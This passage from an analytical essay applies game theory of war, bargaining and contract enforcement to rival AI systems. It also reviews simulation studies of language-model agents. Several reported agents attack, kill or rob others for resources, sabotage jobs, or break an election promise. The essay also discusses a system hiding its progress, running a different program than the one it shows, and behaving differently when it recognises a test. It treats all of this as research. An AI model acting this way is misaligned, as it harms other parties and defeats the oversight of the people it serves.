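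Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a version of the conflict technology that favours defenders. Suppose A and B are again equally productive, and each side's arms count nine times as much as the attacker's when it defends its own output. Each then puts about 17 units into arms instead of 50, and ends up with about 83. But if a single fight decides who gets all the output, and A's arms count four times as much as B's, A arms less and B arms more, and together they still use up half of their resources.

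It therefore matters a great deal whether every system can defend itself easily or only one can. Encryption takes a system little effort, and an attacker who steals the encrypted files may be unable to read them. Dams and chip factories are harder to defend because they are large, fragile and impossible to hide. An AI system's software may be easier to protect than the things it needs in order to run.

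If half of each side's output were out of the other's reach, the two sides in the equal case would each put 25 units into arms instead of 50. An AI system can keep backups of itself, but software is so easy to copy that it was never the main thing worth fighting over, and a backup can't run without chips and electricity. Backups might even make a system more willing to fight, since it could survive losing a battle.

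In this model, the sides arm just as much when fighting ruins much of what they are fighting over. If a fight destroys half of the output whoever wins, arms bring in half as much, but the production they replace is also worth half as much. In the equal case, each side still puts 50 units into arms but now expects to get 25.

The result changes if the loser can destroy its own output and the winner can keep what it made. In the last row of the table, A destroys its output whenever it loses. B then has much less to win, so it cuts its arms from 83 units to 34, and A expects about twice as much as before. An AI system might be able to do this by building chips that stop working without a secret code. B would have to believe that the chips would stop working, and A would have to keep B from stealing the code.

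All these calculations cover a single fight, but victories may build on each other, as in a model by Papazyan (2026) that treats power as an asset competitors can accumulate. In that model, power and resources nearly always end up with a few in large societies where nothing checks this competition. The poorer side's advantage in the one-off model may therefore not last. If A captures B's chips, it can immediately use them to plan its next attack, which human armies have never been able to do with captured equipment.

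## Why rivals might fight although a bargain would cost less

Fighting over a prize uses up part of it. Two rivals who both know roughly how a fight would end could avoid that loss by dividing the prize to match the expected outcome. People go to war anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks what stops them from settling first.

Suppose A and B both want the output of a power plant, which we value at 1. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. A therefore expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 is better for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

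The range of bargains that both sides would prefer to fighting is as wide as their costs of fighting added together, so it exists whenever fighting is costly, however strong one side is. A bargain in that range may still be unfair. If A would win 95% of the time and fighting would cost B more than 5% of what is at stake, B would do better to hand over everything than to fight.

The lack of a police force to stop AI systems from fighting is not enough reason to expect them to fight. Fearon points out that the lack of an enforcer explains why a state can attack, but not why it would choose to attack over a deal that would avoid the losses of fighting. The prospect of gaining from an attack doesn't explain that choice either, because the state could gain more from a deal made under the threat of an attack. Fearon finds three explanations that could work for rational rivals: they have secrets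 and reasons to bluff, they can't bind themselves to keep a deal, or they can't divide the prize.

### Secrets and bluffs

If A and B each think they would win 80% of the time, each expects 0.7 from fighting, and no split gives both that much. But two rational systems with the same information should agree about the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. Both would do better by sharing what they know.

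Rivals may not share their private information, because each also wants a bigger share of the output. Suppose A and B agree that A would win a fight 60% of the time, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.3 of the output, and thinks 0.3 is twice as likely. If A demands 0.7 of the output, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if its cost is 0.3, so A has two chances in three of getting 0.9 and one chance in three of having to fight. If fighting would cost A 0.1, demanding 0.9 gets it about 0.77 on average, which is more than the 0.7 it could have without risking a fight.

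B could announce that fighting would cost it only 0.1, but A would learn nothing from this, because B would say it whatever its real cost, to get A to take less. To convince A, B has to do something it wouldn't dare do if it were bluffing, such as moving its forces up to A's border, and such moves can themselves start a war.

Sometimes a rival can't prove its strength without losing it. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have let them prepare for it. AI systems might have this problem in an extreme form. If B has found a flaw that would let it shut down A's data centres, it can prove this by showing A the flaw, but A will then fix it.

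Secrets probably do more to explain why wars begin than why they continue. Skaperdas (2008), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, notes that fighting quickly reveals how strong each side is, yet the median civil war lasts seven years. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that some wars start because a secret comes out. For example, by 1939 Britain had become more certain of what would satisfy Hitler, and more certain that it would rather fight than grant it.

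### Prizes that can't be divided

If a dam is useful only when whole, no way of dividing it gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war between rational rivals, but he doubts that it often does, because they can usually compensate each other with something else. Whoever gets the dam could send the other some of the electricity. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts.

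Powell thinks that indivisible prizes aren't a separate explanation. Fighting for the dam is a kind of lottery in which A has a 60% chance of winning and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. If they held a real lottery with the same odds, A would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. This would be better even for rivals that enjoy gambling. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 0.3 from fighting. So the lottery works only if B can commit to the result, with a promise that it can't later break and that A can see it can't break.

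### Promises that a stronger side would break

Suppose a mine yields 1 unit of metal a period for ten periods. The winner of a fight takes everything that remains, and fighting costs each side 0.5. A would win with probability 0.6 now, but a software upgrade after the first period will raise this to 0.9. Both sides know all of this.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 5.5 | 3.5 |
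| They agree to a split that both prefer to fighting | 6 | 4 |
| B waits, and A gives it as much as A can credibly promise | 7.6 | 2.4 |

If B waits, A can give it all of the first unit. But from the second period on, A could fight for the remaining 9 units and expect to get 90% of them, minus its cost of 0.5, or 7.6 units. A won't settle for less, so B can get at most 1.4 of the later units, or 2.4 in total. B does better by attacking while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

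A would promise B 4 units to prevent a war, because it would then keep 6 instead of the 5.5 it expects from fighting. B has no reason to believe the promise, since A will be able to get more by breaking it. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fights now to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

Powell shows that a shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war. If A's chance of winning rose by only 0.05 a period, reaching 0.9 in the seventh, the two could avoid war without trusting each other. A could take 0.15 of the first unit, 0.25 of the second and so on up to 0.65 of the sixth, then 0.9 of each of the last four. A would get 6 units in all and B would get 4. At every stage, each would expect 0.5 units more from continuing than from fighting.

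Power might shift more suddenly between AI systems than between states. German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power, but that growth took years. An AI system might install a better version of itself on all its machines overnight. If two systems improve at different speeds, the slower one has a reason to attack before it falls too far behind. The faster one could try to hide its progress, but a rival that knows this won't be reassured by seeing no sign of progress.

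The faster system could also give away some of its new strength, as Fearon says rising states have sometimes done. If A shared enough of its improvement with B to keep its own chance of winning from rising above 0.75, it could credibly leave B up to 3.75 units, and B would no longer need to attack. Software is much easier to share than territory, so this may be one of the better reasons to hope that AI systems would avoid such fights.

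Promises can also fail when whoever strikes first has a big advantage. In the power plant example, A might win 75% of the time if it struck first but only 45% if B did. A would then attack unless it got at least 0.65 of the output, and B would attack unless A got at most 0.55, so no split would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars between states by itself, since the great powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it mostly narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve. A surprise attack on software could be more one-sided than any attack possible in 1914, but this is a guess.

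Some concessions also change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. If B gave A chips to keep the peace, A could use them to become stronger and then demand more. Fearon finds that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning. Chips are therefore safer to bargain over than a dam, because B can hand them over a few at a time.

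### When patience makes war more likely

Patient AI systems might still fight each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, find that war can become more likely as the future becomes more important. The usual theory of repeated dealing suggests the opposite, because an agent that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later, so the more it cares about the future, the less it will want to cheat.

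Skaperdas gives an example with two periods. Two rivals have 50 units to divide in each period, and each has to put 10 units into arms. If they compromise, each ends up with 15 units a period. If they fight in the first period, the fighting destroys 10 of the 50 units and each has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 10 units after spending on arms. The loser is eliminated, so in the second period the winner gets all 50 units and needs no arms. Before the fight, each side therefore expects 25 units from the second period.

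Compared with compromise, fighting therefore leaves each side 5 units worse off in this period and 10 units better off in the next. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. Both sides prefer to fight when the discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.9, for example, each side expects 32.5 units from fighting and 28.5 from compromise, while at 0.3 it expects 17.5 from fighting and 19.5 from compromise.

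The usual theory assumes that an agent who gets cheated will still be there to retaliate, but the loser of this kind of fight is gone. Peace also uses up resources because both sides have to keep arming, while a victory ends that spending. The further ahead the rivals look, the more of that spending they take into account. Powell similarly notes that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate it.

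Garfinkel and Skaperdas say the result depends on two conditions, that the rivals can't enforce a long-term agreement on arms and that war changes their future positions in a way that peace doesn't. In the example, if the rivals could agree to disarm, each would get 25 units a period and neither would want to fight. If the winner still had to put 10 units into arms against another rival, fighting would lose each side 5 units today and gain it only 5 tomorrow, so neither would fight if it valued tomorrow even slightly less than today. By that reasoning, a world with two AI systems might be more dangerous than one with several.

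AI systems could be extremely patient, because they don't age and their goals may have no deadline. A would have to be very patient to put off its proofs for 50 periods. But Skaperdas also notes that rivals who value the future more are more likely to invest in institutions for managing conflict. When he wrote, nobody had worked out the combined effect.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems are programs, so one can read another's code, whereas states can't directly observe each other's intentions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how reading each other's code could let rivals cooperate even if they meet only once.

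His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose A and B each decide once, at the same time, whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Rational players who can't make commitments both attack, so each gets 1 instead of 3.

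Now suppose that each player submits a program that reads the other's program before deciding whether to attack. Both submit the same program, which attacks unless the other program is identical to it. Since the programs match, neither attacks and each player gets 3. If B submitted anything else, A's program would attack, and B would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't need a court or a second meeting, because the punishment comes in the same round as the offence.

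Peace that depends on an exact match is fragile, since one extra blank line in B's program would make A's attack. Caspar Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looks for programs that don't require an exact match. One such program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. The 5% chance keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever, and they always end up cooperating. Against one of them, a program that always attacks gets only 1.15 on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* finds that programs of this kind can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can unless they use the same random numbers.

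Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that suitable programs can sustain any outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their best to hold it down. In the example, this minimum is 1, so the possible bargains include some very unequal ones. Programs under which B never attacks and A attacks half the time would give A 3.5 and B 1.5, and B couldn't do better by submitting a different program. A and B therefore still have to agree on a bargain, even if they can keep it by reading each other's programs.

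A promise written into A's program could prevent the war over the mine, and A would want to make it. But A is about to change its software, so B would also need to know that the improved version will keep the promise.

B would first have to know that the program it is reading is the one A runs. Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer runs whatever the players submit, and A and B don't have one. A could show B a peaceful program and run another. Comparing digital fingerprints would show that two files are the same, but not which file controls A's robots. Some processors can sign a statement about which program they have loaded, but then B has to trust the processor and whoever made it. If B supplied the processor, A might worry that B had put something else in it. A might also have other machines that B has never seen.

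B may not learn much from A's program, even if it is the right one. A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, and researchers who can read every one of them still can't reliably predict what the model will do. B could test a copy of A in simulated situations, but the copy might behave differently if it recognised the test.

Revealing more than the other side is also risky. If B could read A's program but A couldn't read B's, B would see that A would accept any share above 0.5, so it would offer 0.51. B could also look for security flaws, or copy A's methods for making chips. They could show each other their programs in small pieces, but B might be able to exploit a single serious flaw in the first piece. They could instead build a new system together and let it make the decisions they disagree about, which would be a step towards merging.

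### Racing to commit

If AI systems could make commitments easily, they might instead get into a commitment race, in which each side gains by binding itself before the other does. In Fearon's simplest model, A acts first and takes 0.7 of the prize, the most that B will accept without fighting. A could get nearly as much by rewriting itself so that it would fight unless it got 0.69, and proving to B that it had done so. B would then do best to accept 0.31, because it expects only 0.3 from fighting. But if B bound itself first, it could leave A with 0.51.

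| Who binds itself | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, and they agree on an even split of the savings | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only A | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Only B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Both, so they fight | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If both bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, they fight. Each gains 0.09 by binding itself if the other hasn't, and loses 0.01 if the other has. A therefore expects to gain by binding itself unless it thinks B is more than 90% likely to do the same. In one equilibrium, each side binds itself with probability 0.9, and they fight 81% of the time. Smaller demands make fighting less likely. If A demanded 0.65 and B demanded 0.45, they would fight only a quarter of the time in the corresponding equilibrium.

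Knowing less can be an advantage in a race to commit first. Once A learns that B has committed itself, A's best option is to give in, so A would rather commit before it finds out. Governments usually take a while to commit themselves, but an AI system might be able to do it within seconds of discovering a rival, before it knows much about what the rival wants.

Commitment races may be less of a danger if it is hard for a system to prove which program it is running. A system gains nothing by making a commitment that its rival can't verify, because the rival won't give in to it. But the same difficulty would stop them from using program equilibrium to avoid fighting.

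Programs can also make subtler commitments than a fixed demand. B could bind itself to refuse half the time if A demands 0.69. Demanding 0.69 would then give A an expected share of about 0.595, slightly less than the 0.6 it would get if it asked for that and B agreed. Refusing half the time would lower B's expected share only from 0.31 to 0.305. But this deters A only if A sees B's program before binding itself, and it works smoothly only if both accept that 0.6 is a reasonable share for A.

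## What AI agents do when they can trade, share or attack

The theory of trade, arming and bargaining predicts what A and B would do if they were rational and wanted to get as much as possible. Researchers have also observed how AI agents built on language models behave in small simulated worlds, where an agent that runs out of food or energy stops running. In some of these worlds, agents can also kill each other. In Project Deal and Project Swap, by contrast, Claude couldn't steal anything and would have kept running even if it had made no deals.

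### Worlds where agents can attack

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent with none left dies. Agents can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku).

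When energy was plentiful, some agents shared it freely. GPT-4o shared most readily, though it also attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini shared little and mostly reproduced. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Killing the other agent would extend an agent's life by at most 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials and both Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of its trials.

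These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials, too few for precise estimates. GPT-4o probably attacked in five of its six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials, which doesn't fit Masumori and Ikegami's claim that the larger models are the aggressive ones.

The trials can't show whether agents prefer taking to trading, because energy is the only good and nobody can produce more of it. Two agents could only trade energy now for energy later, and neither could expect to have any later.

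In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) let agents both trade and attack. Sixteen agents, all running on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected food and tokens on a small grid. Each turn, an agent could gather, move, rest, train, offer a trade, or spend a token to injure another agent. Pasichnyk varied how much food each agent used up per turn, while the food supply stayed at 24 units a turn. The second column below is calculated from that supply.

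| Food each agent needs per turn | Agents the supply could feed | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 12 | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Attacks outnumber trades in every run. Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate hardship, but the peak of 29 trades comes from a single run. Total trades fall under greater hardship partly because agents die sooner. The harshest run had 0.4 trades a turn, about twice as many as the mildest runs.

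Scarcer food didn't make these agents noticeably more violent. Attacks made up roughly 12% of all actions when food was least scarce and 9% when it was most scarce. More strikingly, only three or four agents were alive at the end in the least scarce setting, even though there was enough food for 12.

In another run, agents could also reproduce and send messages. They needed 2 units of food a turn, as in the mildest setting, but no agent attacked another in 40 turns. Pasichnyk suggests that agents saw no point in attacking possible mates. That may be right, but the grid was also smaller, and one run isn't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

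An older experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found even more taking. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each had some land and could farm, trade, donate or rob. Each agent ate 1 unit of food a day and could farm about 5 from its starting land, so few needed to rob. Still, 39% of their actions were robberies. Another 13% were offers to trade, but agents accepted only a third of these, and none donated anything.

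A victim could submit permanently to a robber in return for protection. Once every agent had submitted to the same robber, robberies fell to 4% of actions and trade offers rose to 23%, although agents accepted a slightly smaller share of those offers. But Dai and colleagues had written self-interest, aggressiveness and a desire for status into the prompts, so the robberies aren't surprising.

### Worlds without theft

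The agents in *AI Agent Economics* could send messages, give energy away, vote, stand for office and work, but they could not steal or attack. Each world had six agents and lasted up to 25 days. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT models or on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that earned nothing would last about eight days at the average rate of calls. The only new energy came from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers.

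In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy, averaging 1.6 units, though two of the worlds had none. In 30 cases, an agent that didn't have enough energy for the next day received enough to get through it. Borrowers also returned 18 loans within a day. In three cases, an agent voted for a candidate in exchange for work, and the candidate won and gave it the work.

So some exchange did arise without a market, but these economies were far from self-sustaining. The agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds. They earned 944 units of energy and used roughly four times as much, so in von Neumann's terms these economies were shrinking. The agents lived mainly on the energy they had started with and lasted 11 days on average.

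One separate world had no puzzles, and its agents made no transfers. The study infers that energy, elections and a way to make transfers aren't enough, and that agents also need something to produce. The evidence for this is weak. All six agents in that world stopped because they reached a limit on calls to their models, not because they ran out of energy, so a gift of energy wouldn't have kept any of them running.

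The main experiment compared two kinds of elected leader. In six worlds, the winner was an "allocator" who decided which agents got the day's puzzles. In the other six, the winner was a figurehead, and the system handed out the puzzles at random. Since the campaigns and elections were the same, any difference between the two groups should come from the leader's control over who got puzzles.

Allocators made their worlds more unequal, raising the study's inequality score by 0.085. The score averages inequality in work received and in energy held, and 0 means that everyone has the same. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 times. Allocators gave themselves more of the work, but in their worlds work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest stretch any agent spent without work was shorter, than in worlds without them.

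An allocator couldn't take another agent's energy, but it could give that agent no work until its energy ran out. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for support, but after winning, it gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted that it had broken its promise. So even where agents can't steal, an agent that controls what the others need can do something close to appropriation.

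In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents used energy for every piece of text they generated, and larger models used more. The five agents ran on small open models. Each day, an agent could answer an exam question to earn energy, donate energy, or do nothing. An agent with no energy stopped, but a donation could restart it. The prompts gave survival as the agents' main motive, followed by an instruction to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

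In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. Those told to maximise total energy made dozens of donations, nearly all to the two largest models, which kept running out. When the researchers made every model use the same amount of energy for each piece of text, no agent ran out or donated under either instruction.

The donors probably harmed the group they were trying to help, because they revived the two largest models, which earned back less than half of the energy they used. The three smaller models all earned more than they used under the selfish instruction, but none of the five did under the cooperative one.

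In another version, an agent could sabotage a job so that nobody got the reward for it. Agents did this only four times, all in the selfish version. This isn't much evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the saboteur's turn and, unlike robbery, brought it no energy.

### Taking too much from a shared stock

Agents can also take from each other by using more than their share of a common resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a well-known test of this, GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, the lake refills. If one catches 30 instead, only 60 tons are there the next month, and the same catches would empty the lake.

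The agents could only fish and talk. More than half of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, but this fell to 33% when the researchers added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. Many failures looked like bad planning rather than greed, since the models that did poorly were also bad at predicting the long-term effects of their catches.

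Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Agents now needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. With plenty of fish, groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving 52.5% of the time. When agents could write laws and vote on them, the rate rose to 75%, though the improvement was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

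In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Groups avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them. One solution was to exile an agent by law, so that the other four could take its share. Across all versions, agents often proposed such laws, but they passed only 1.6% of those that named the agent to be exiled. When Rehm added a reserve of 100 units to the harshest version, agents almost stopped proposing exile, and groups avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs.

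Altruism helps agents only if they also judge well how much to take. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of larger models survived longer in harsh conditions when prompted to be altruistic, but altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes took too little and starved.

The designs differ so much that their results can't simply be added together.

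| Study | Ways to give or trade | Ways to take or harm | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami, paired trials | Gifts | Killing, which brings the victim's energy | No new energy at all |
| Pasichnyk | Trade | Attacks | Food for 3 to 12 of 16 agents |
| Dai and colleagues | Trade, gifts | Robbery | Farming yields about five times what an agent eats |
| *AI Agent Economics* | Gifts, loans, votes for work | Only withholding work | Puzzles worth over twice what six agents use, but agents seldom solve them |
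| Hansen and colleagues | Gifts | Sabotage, in one version | Larger models use more than they earn |
| Rehm | Redistribution by law | Exile by law | Fish for four of five agents, at worst |

Only two of these studies let agents choose between trading and using force, and in both the agents used force more. But both studies used old models, and one prompted its agents to be aggressive, so we can't conclude from them that current models prefer force. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a design closer to the jungle, in which one agent has the right to take everything left in a shared pool.

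None of these worlds tests the theory of arming, because agents couldn't divide their resources between production and defence. They also couldn't build anything that lasts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing simulation counts as a real society of AI agents, partly because the ones where agents pursue their own goals are small and constrained.

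### Whether the agents are acting out human stories

Language models learn about hunger and violence from text written mostly by people. Stories about castaways with too little food tend to include a murder or a sacrifice. An agent that attacks its neighbour may only be continuing such a story. If so, we would learn about human fiction from the experiments rather than about AI systems with needs of their own.

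The agents sometimes sound like fictional characters. One told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami think that the models absorbed habits of survival from human writing. They didn't tell the agents to survive, but their prompt did tell them that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others. When the researchers kept the rules the same but added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. If there were six trials of each kind, though, a change as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

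Rehm has much more data on the effect of wording, from thousands of votes on a single law. When the law would remove the voter, changing one sentence of the prompt could raise approval from 2.5% to 91%. *Survival Games*, in which a robot and two simulated humans compete for food, also found that prompts strongly affected how often the robot acted unethically.

The best opposing evidence comes from *AI Agent Economics*, which varied the wording and the consequences separately across four matched worlds.

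| Change | Transfers before | Transfers after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence telling agents to survive | 41 | 46 |
| Replace political terms with neutral ones | 41 | 47 |
| Let agents continue even with no energy | 41 | 1 |

Removing the sentence about survival from the prompt made no apparent difference, which suggests that the agents were not just acting out a survival story. Transfers nearly stopped when running out of energy no longer mattered, but agents still competed for work and made 36 promises of access to it.

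However, nearly all of the drop came from two GPT worlds, since the DeepSeek agents hardly made any transfers even before the changes. Agents in the two GPT worlds made 12 loans before the changes and none after any of them, even when the researchers had only replaced some political terms. New names for political offices seem unlikely to stop agents from lending, so those 12 loans may have been a fluke, which is a risk of relying on so few worlds.

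Other studies also suggest that agents' behavior depends on their circumstances. Hansen and colleagues' cooperative agents stopped donating when nobody was in danger. In *Artificial Leviathan*, changing the number that described an agent's aggressiveness had little effect, while agents that could remember more of their past fights submitted sooner. In Rehm's votes on self-removal, five versions of the prompt gave results within 9 percentage points of each other when fish were plentiful, but almost 90 points apart when there were too few to go round.

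This evidence rules out the simplest version of the objection, that agents follow a script whatever happens to them. The agents could still be imitating stories, because characters in stories respond to consequences too. A novelist would have characters share food with someone who is starving and stop once nobody can starve.

Imitation is easier to detect when the choice that makes a good story isn't a good decision. In *The Energy Society*, agents kept reviving the two largest models, even though this worked against the goal they had been given. They may have been imitating familiar stories in which a hero rescues a fallen companion. They might equally have been bad at arithmetic, as small models often are.

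When agents learn about consequences by reading the prompt, it is also hard to separate the effect of those consequences from the effect of how they are worded. An agent that kills its neighbour on the first step has never seen another agent run out of energy, so it is acting on a sentence in the prompt.

If A and B were descended from language models, they might share these habits, and imitation would be a reason to take the experiments seriously. But their habits would be hard to predict, because models differ. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked in the paired trials, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in Pasichnyk's arena. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), where agents could get resources by harming humans, some models almost never did so and others did it up to 36 times per simulation, even when resources were abundant. A system that had run a power plant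 for years might also have learned more from its own successes and failures than from text.

A better test would give current models two goods, different costs of producing them, and the ability to trade, steal and defend. The prompt would leave out how profitable theft is, so agents would have to find out by trying, as the fruit traders in DeepMind's simulation had to discover barter. Researchers could then make theft less profitable without changing the prompt, and see whether the agents started to trade.

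## Who would enforce property and contracts among AI systems

In *Artificial Leviathan*, robberies nearly stopped once every agent had submitted to the same robber in return for protection. A and B could look for a protector too, but any protector strong enough to stop thieves can also rob its clients, so they might prefer to try managing without one.

### Repeated dealing

Suppose AI systems A and B trade once per period, and each honest trade is worth 1 unit to A. A could instead keep B's delivery and send nothing back, which would earn it 4 units once, but B would never trade with it again. If δ is A's discount factor, trading honestly forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) units to A, which is at least 4 when δ is 0.75 or higher. A would therefore trade honestly at a δ of 0.9, where doing so is worth 10 units, but steal at 0.5, where it is worth only 2.

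Smaller deals make honesty easier. If A never held more than 2 units' worth of B's goods, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough to keep A honest. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on this effect when they propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. They expect these rights to favour peace by letting people and AI systems make many small trades, but they also identify ways catastrophic conflict could still happen.

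Honesty is harder to sustain when theft is noticed late or the trade might end. If B takes an extra period to notice a theft, A can steal twice, and the threshold discount factor rises to about 0.87. Suppose instead that A is perfectly patient but thinks there is a 30% chance in any period that B will learn to make what it now buys from A. A's effective discount factor is then 0.7, and it steals. If both know which trade will be the last, A has no reason to be honest in that one. B therefore won't deliver its side, so the trade before it becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade.

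Partners who expect to keep dealing with each other can leave much of their agreement unwritten. Hadfield and Koh describe how firms rely on informal understandings, which can adapt to events that no contract mentions. People often sustain such arrangements by paying each other when circumstances change. Many current AI agents pursue a narrow target, such as the number of customers served, so they would need money or some record of favours to compensate each other in this way.

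### Reputation and cheap names

Suppose A has ten partners and trades with each in turn. If only the victim punishes a theft, A loses one trade in ten and is better off being honest only if its discount factor is above about 0.97. If the victim warns the other nine and they all refuse to deal with A, the threshold falls back to 0.75.

This works only if A can't come back under another name. If it could change names freely, it could earn 4 units every period by robbing one stranger after another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies this problem on the internet and finds that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established traders. It also proves that, in its model, no other arrangement does much better.

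In our example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the dues have to be at least 3.3 units to make theft unprofitable. Honest newcomers have to pay them too, so they lose a third of the 10 units they could expect from trading.

A and B would find it hard to hide behind new names, because a dam can't be moved. An AI agent that rents computing power by the hour isn't tied to a place in this way. It could also launch a hundred copies of itself to pose as satisfied customers. But copying can also make reputation a stronger deterrent to cheating. If one copy of a model cheats, anyone who knows that other traders run on the same model has reason to distrust them all.

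Long lives may not help sustain cooperation either. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their own records. Cooperation always breaks down if the traders are long-lived, but sometimes survives if their lives are of medium length. This casts doubt on the hope that ageless AI systems would protect their reputations. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether one accidental breach should blacklist an agent forever. Erasing old records might sometimes sustain cooperation better.

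### Escrow and automatic contracts

Traders who have no reputation can use escrow, in which a third party holds the goods or payment until both sides have done what they promised. A program can act as the third party for things that exist only as data. If A wants to buy a proof of a theorem from B, A can lock the payment in a program that checks the proof and pays B if every step is valid, so neither side has to trust the other.

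The program can't directly check whether a crate of chips has reached the dam, or whether the chips will still work next year. It has to rely on a sensor or a witness, and whoever controls the sensor can falsify its readings. A deposit can still deter cheating, but it has to be larger when cheating is harder to prove. If B would gain 3 units by sending bad chips, a deposit of 3 deters B as long as the buyer can always prove the fault. If the buyer can prove it only half the time, the deposit has to be 6. B can't use the deposit for anything else while it is locked up.

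The escrow holder might also steal the deposits. If it holds 200 units and has a discount factor of 0.9, it must earn at least 20 units in fees each period to prefer staying honest. Traders can avoid this risk by running the escrow program on many computers that no single party controls. But such a program can only transfer things that exist on those computers. It can transfer the title to a power plant, for example, but it can't remove the previous owner's robots guarding the plant.

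Hadfield and Koh report an experiment in which learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other, but they add that real contracts are incomplete. If an AI system has promised a buyer a fixed amount of power and a drought empties its reservoir, an automatic contract will take the system's deposit whether or not the buyer would have thought this fair.

### A protector that stays

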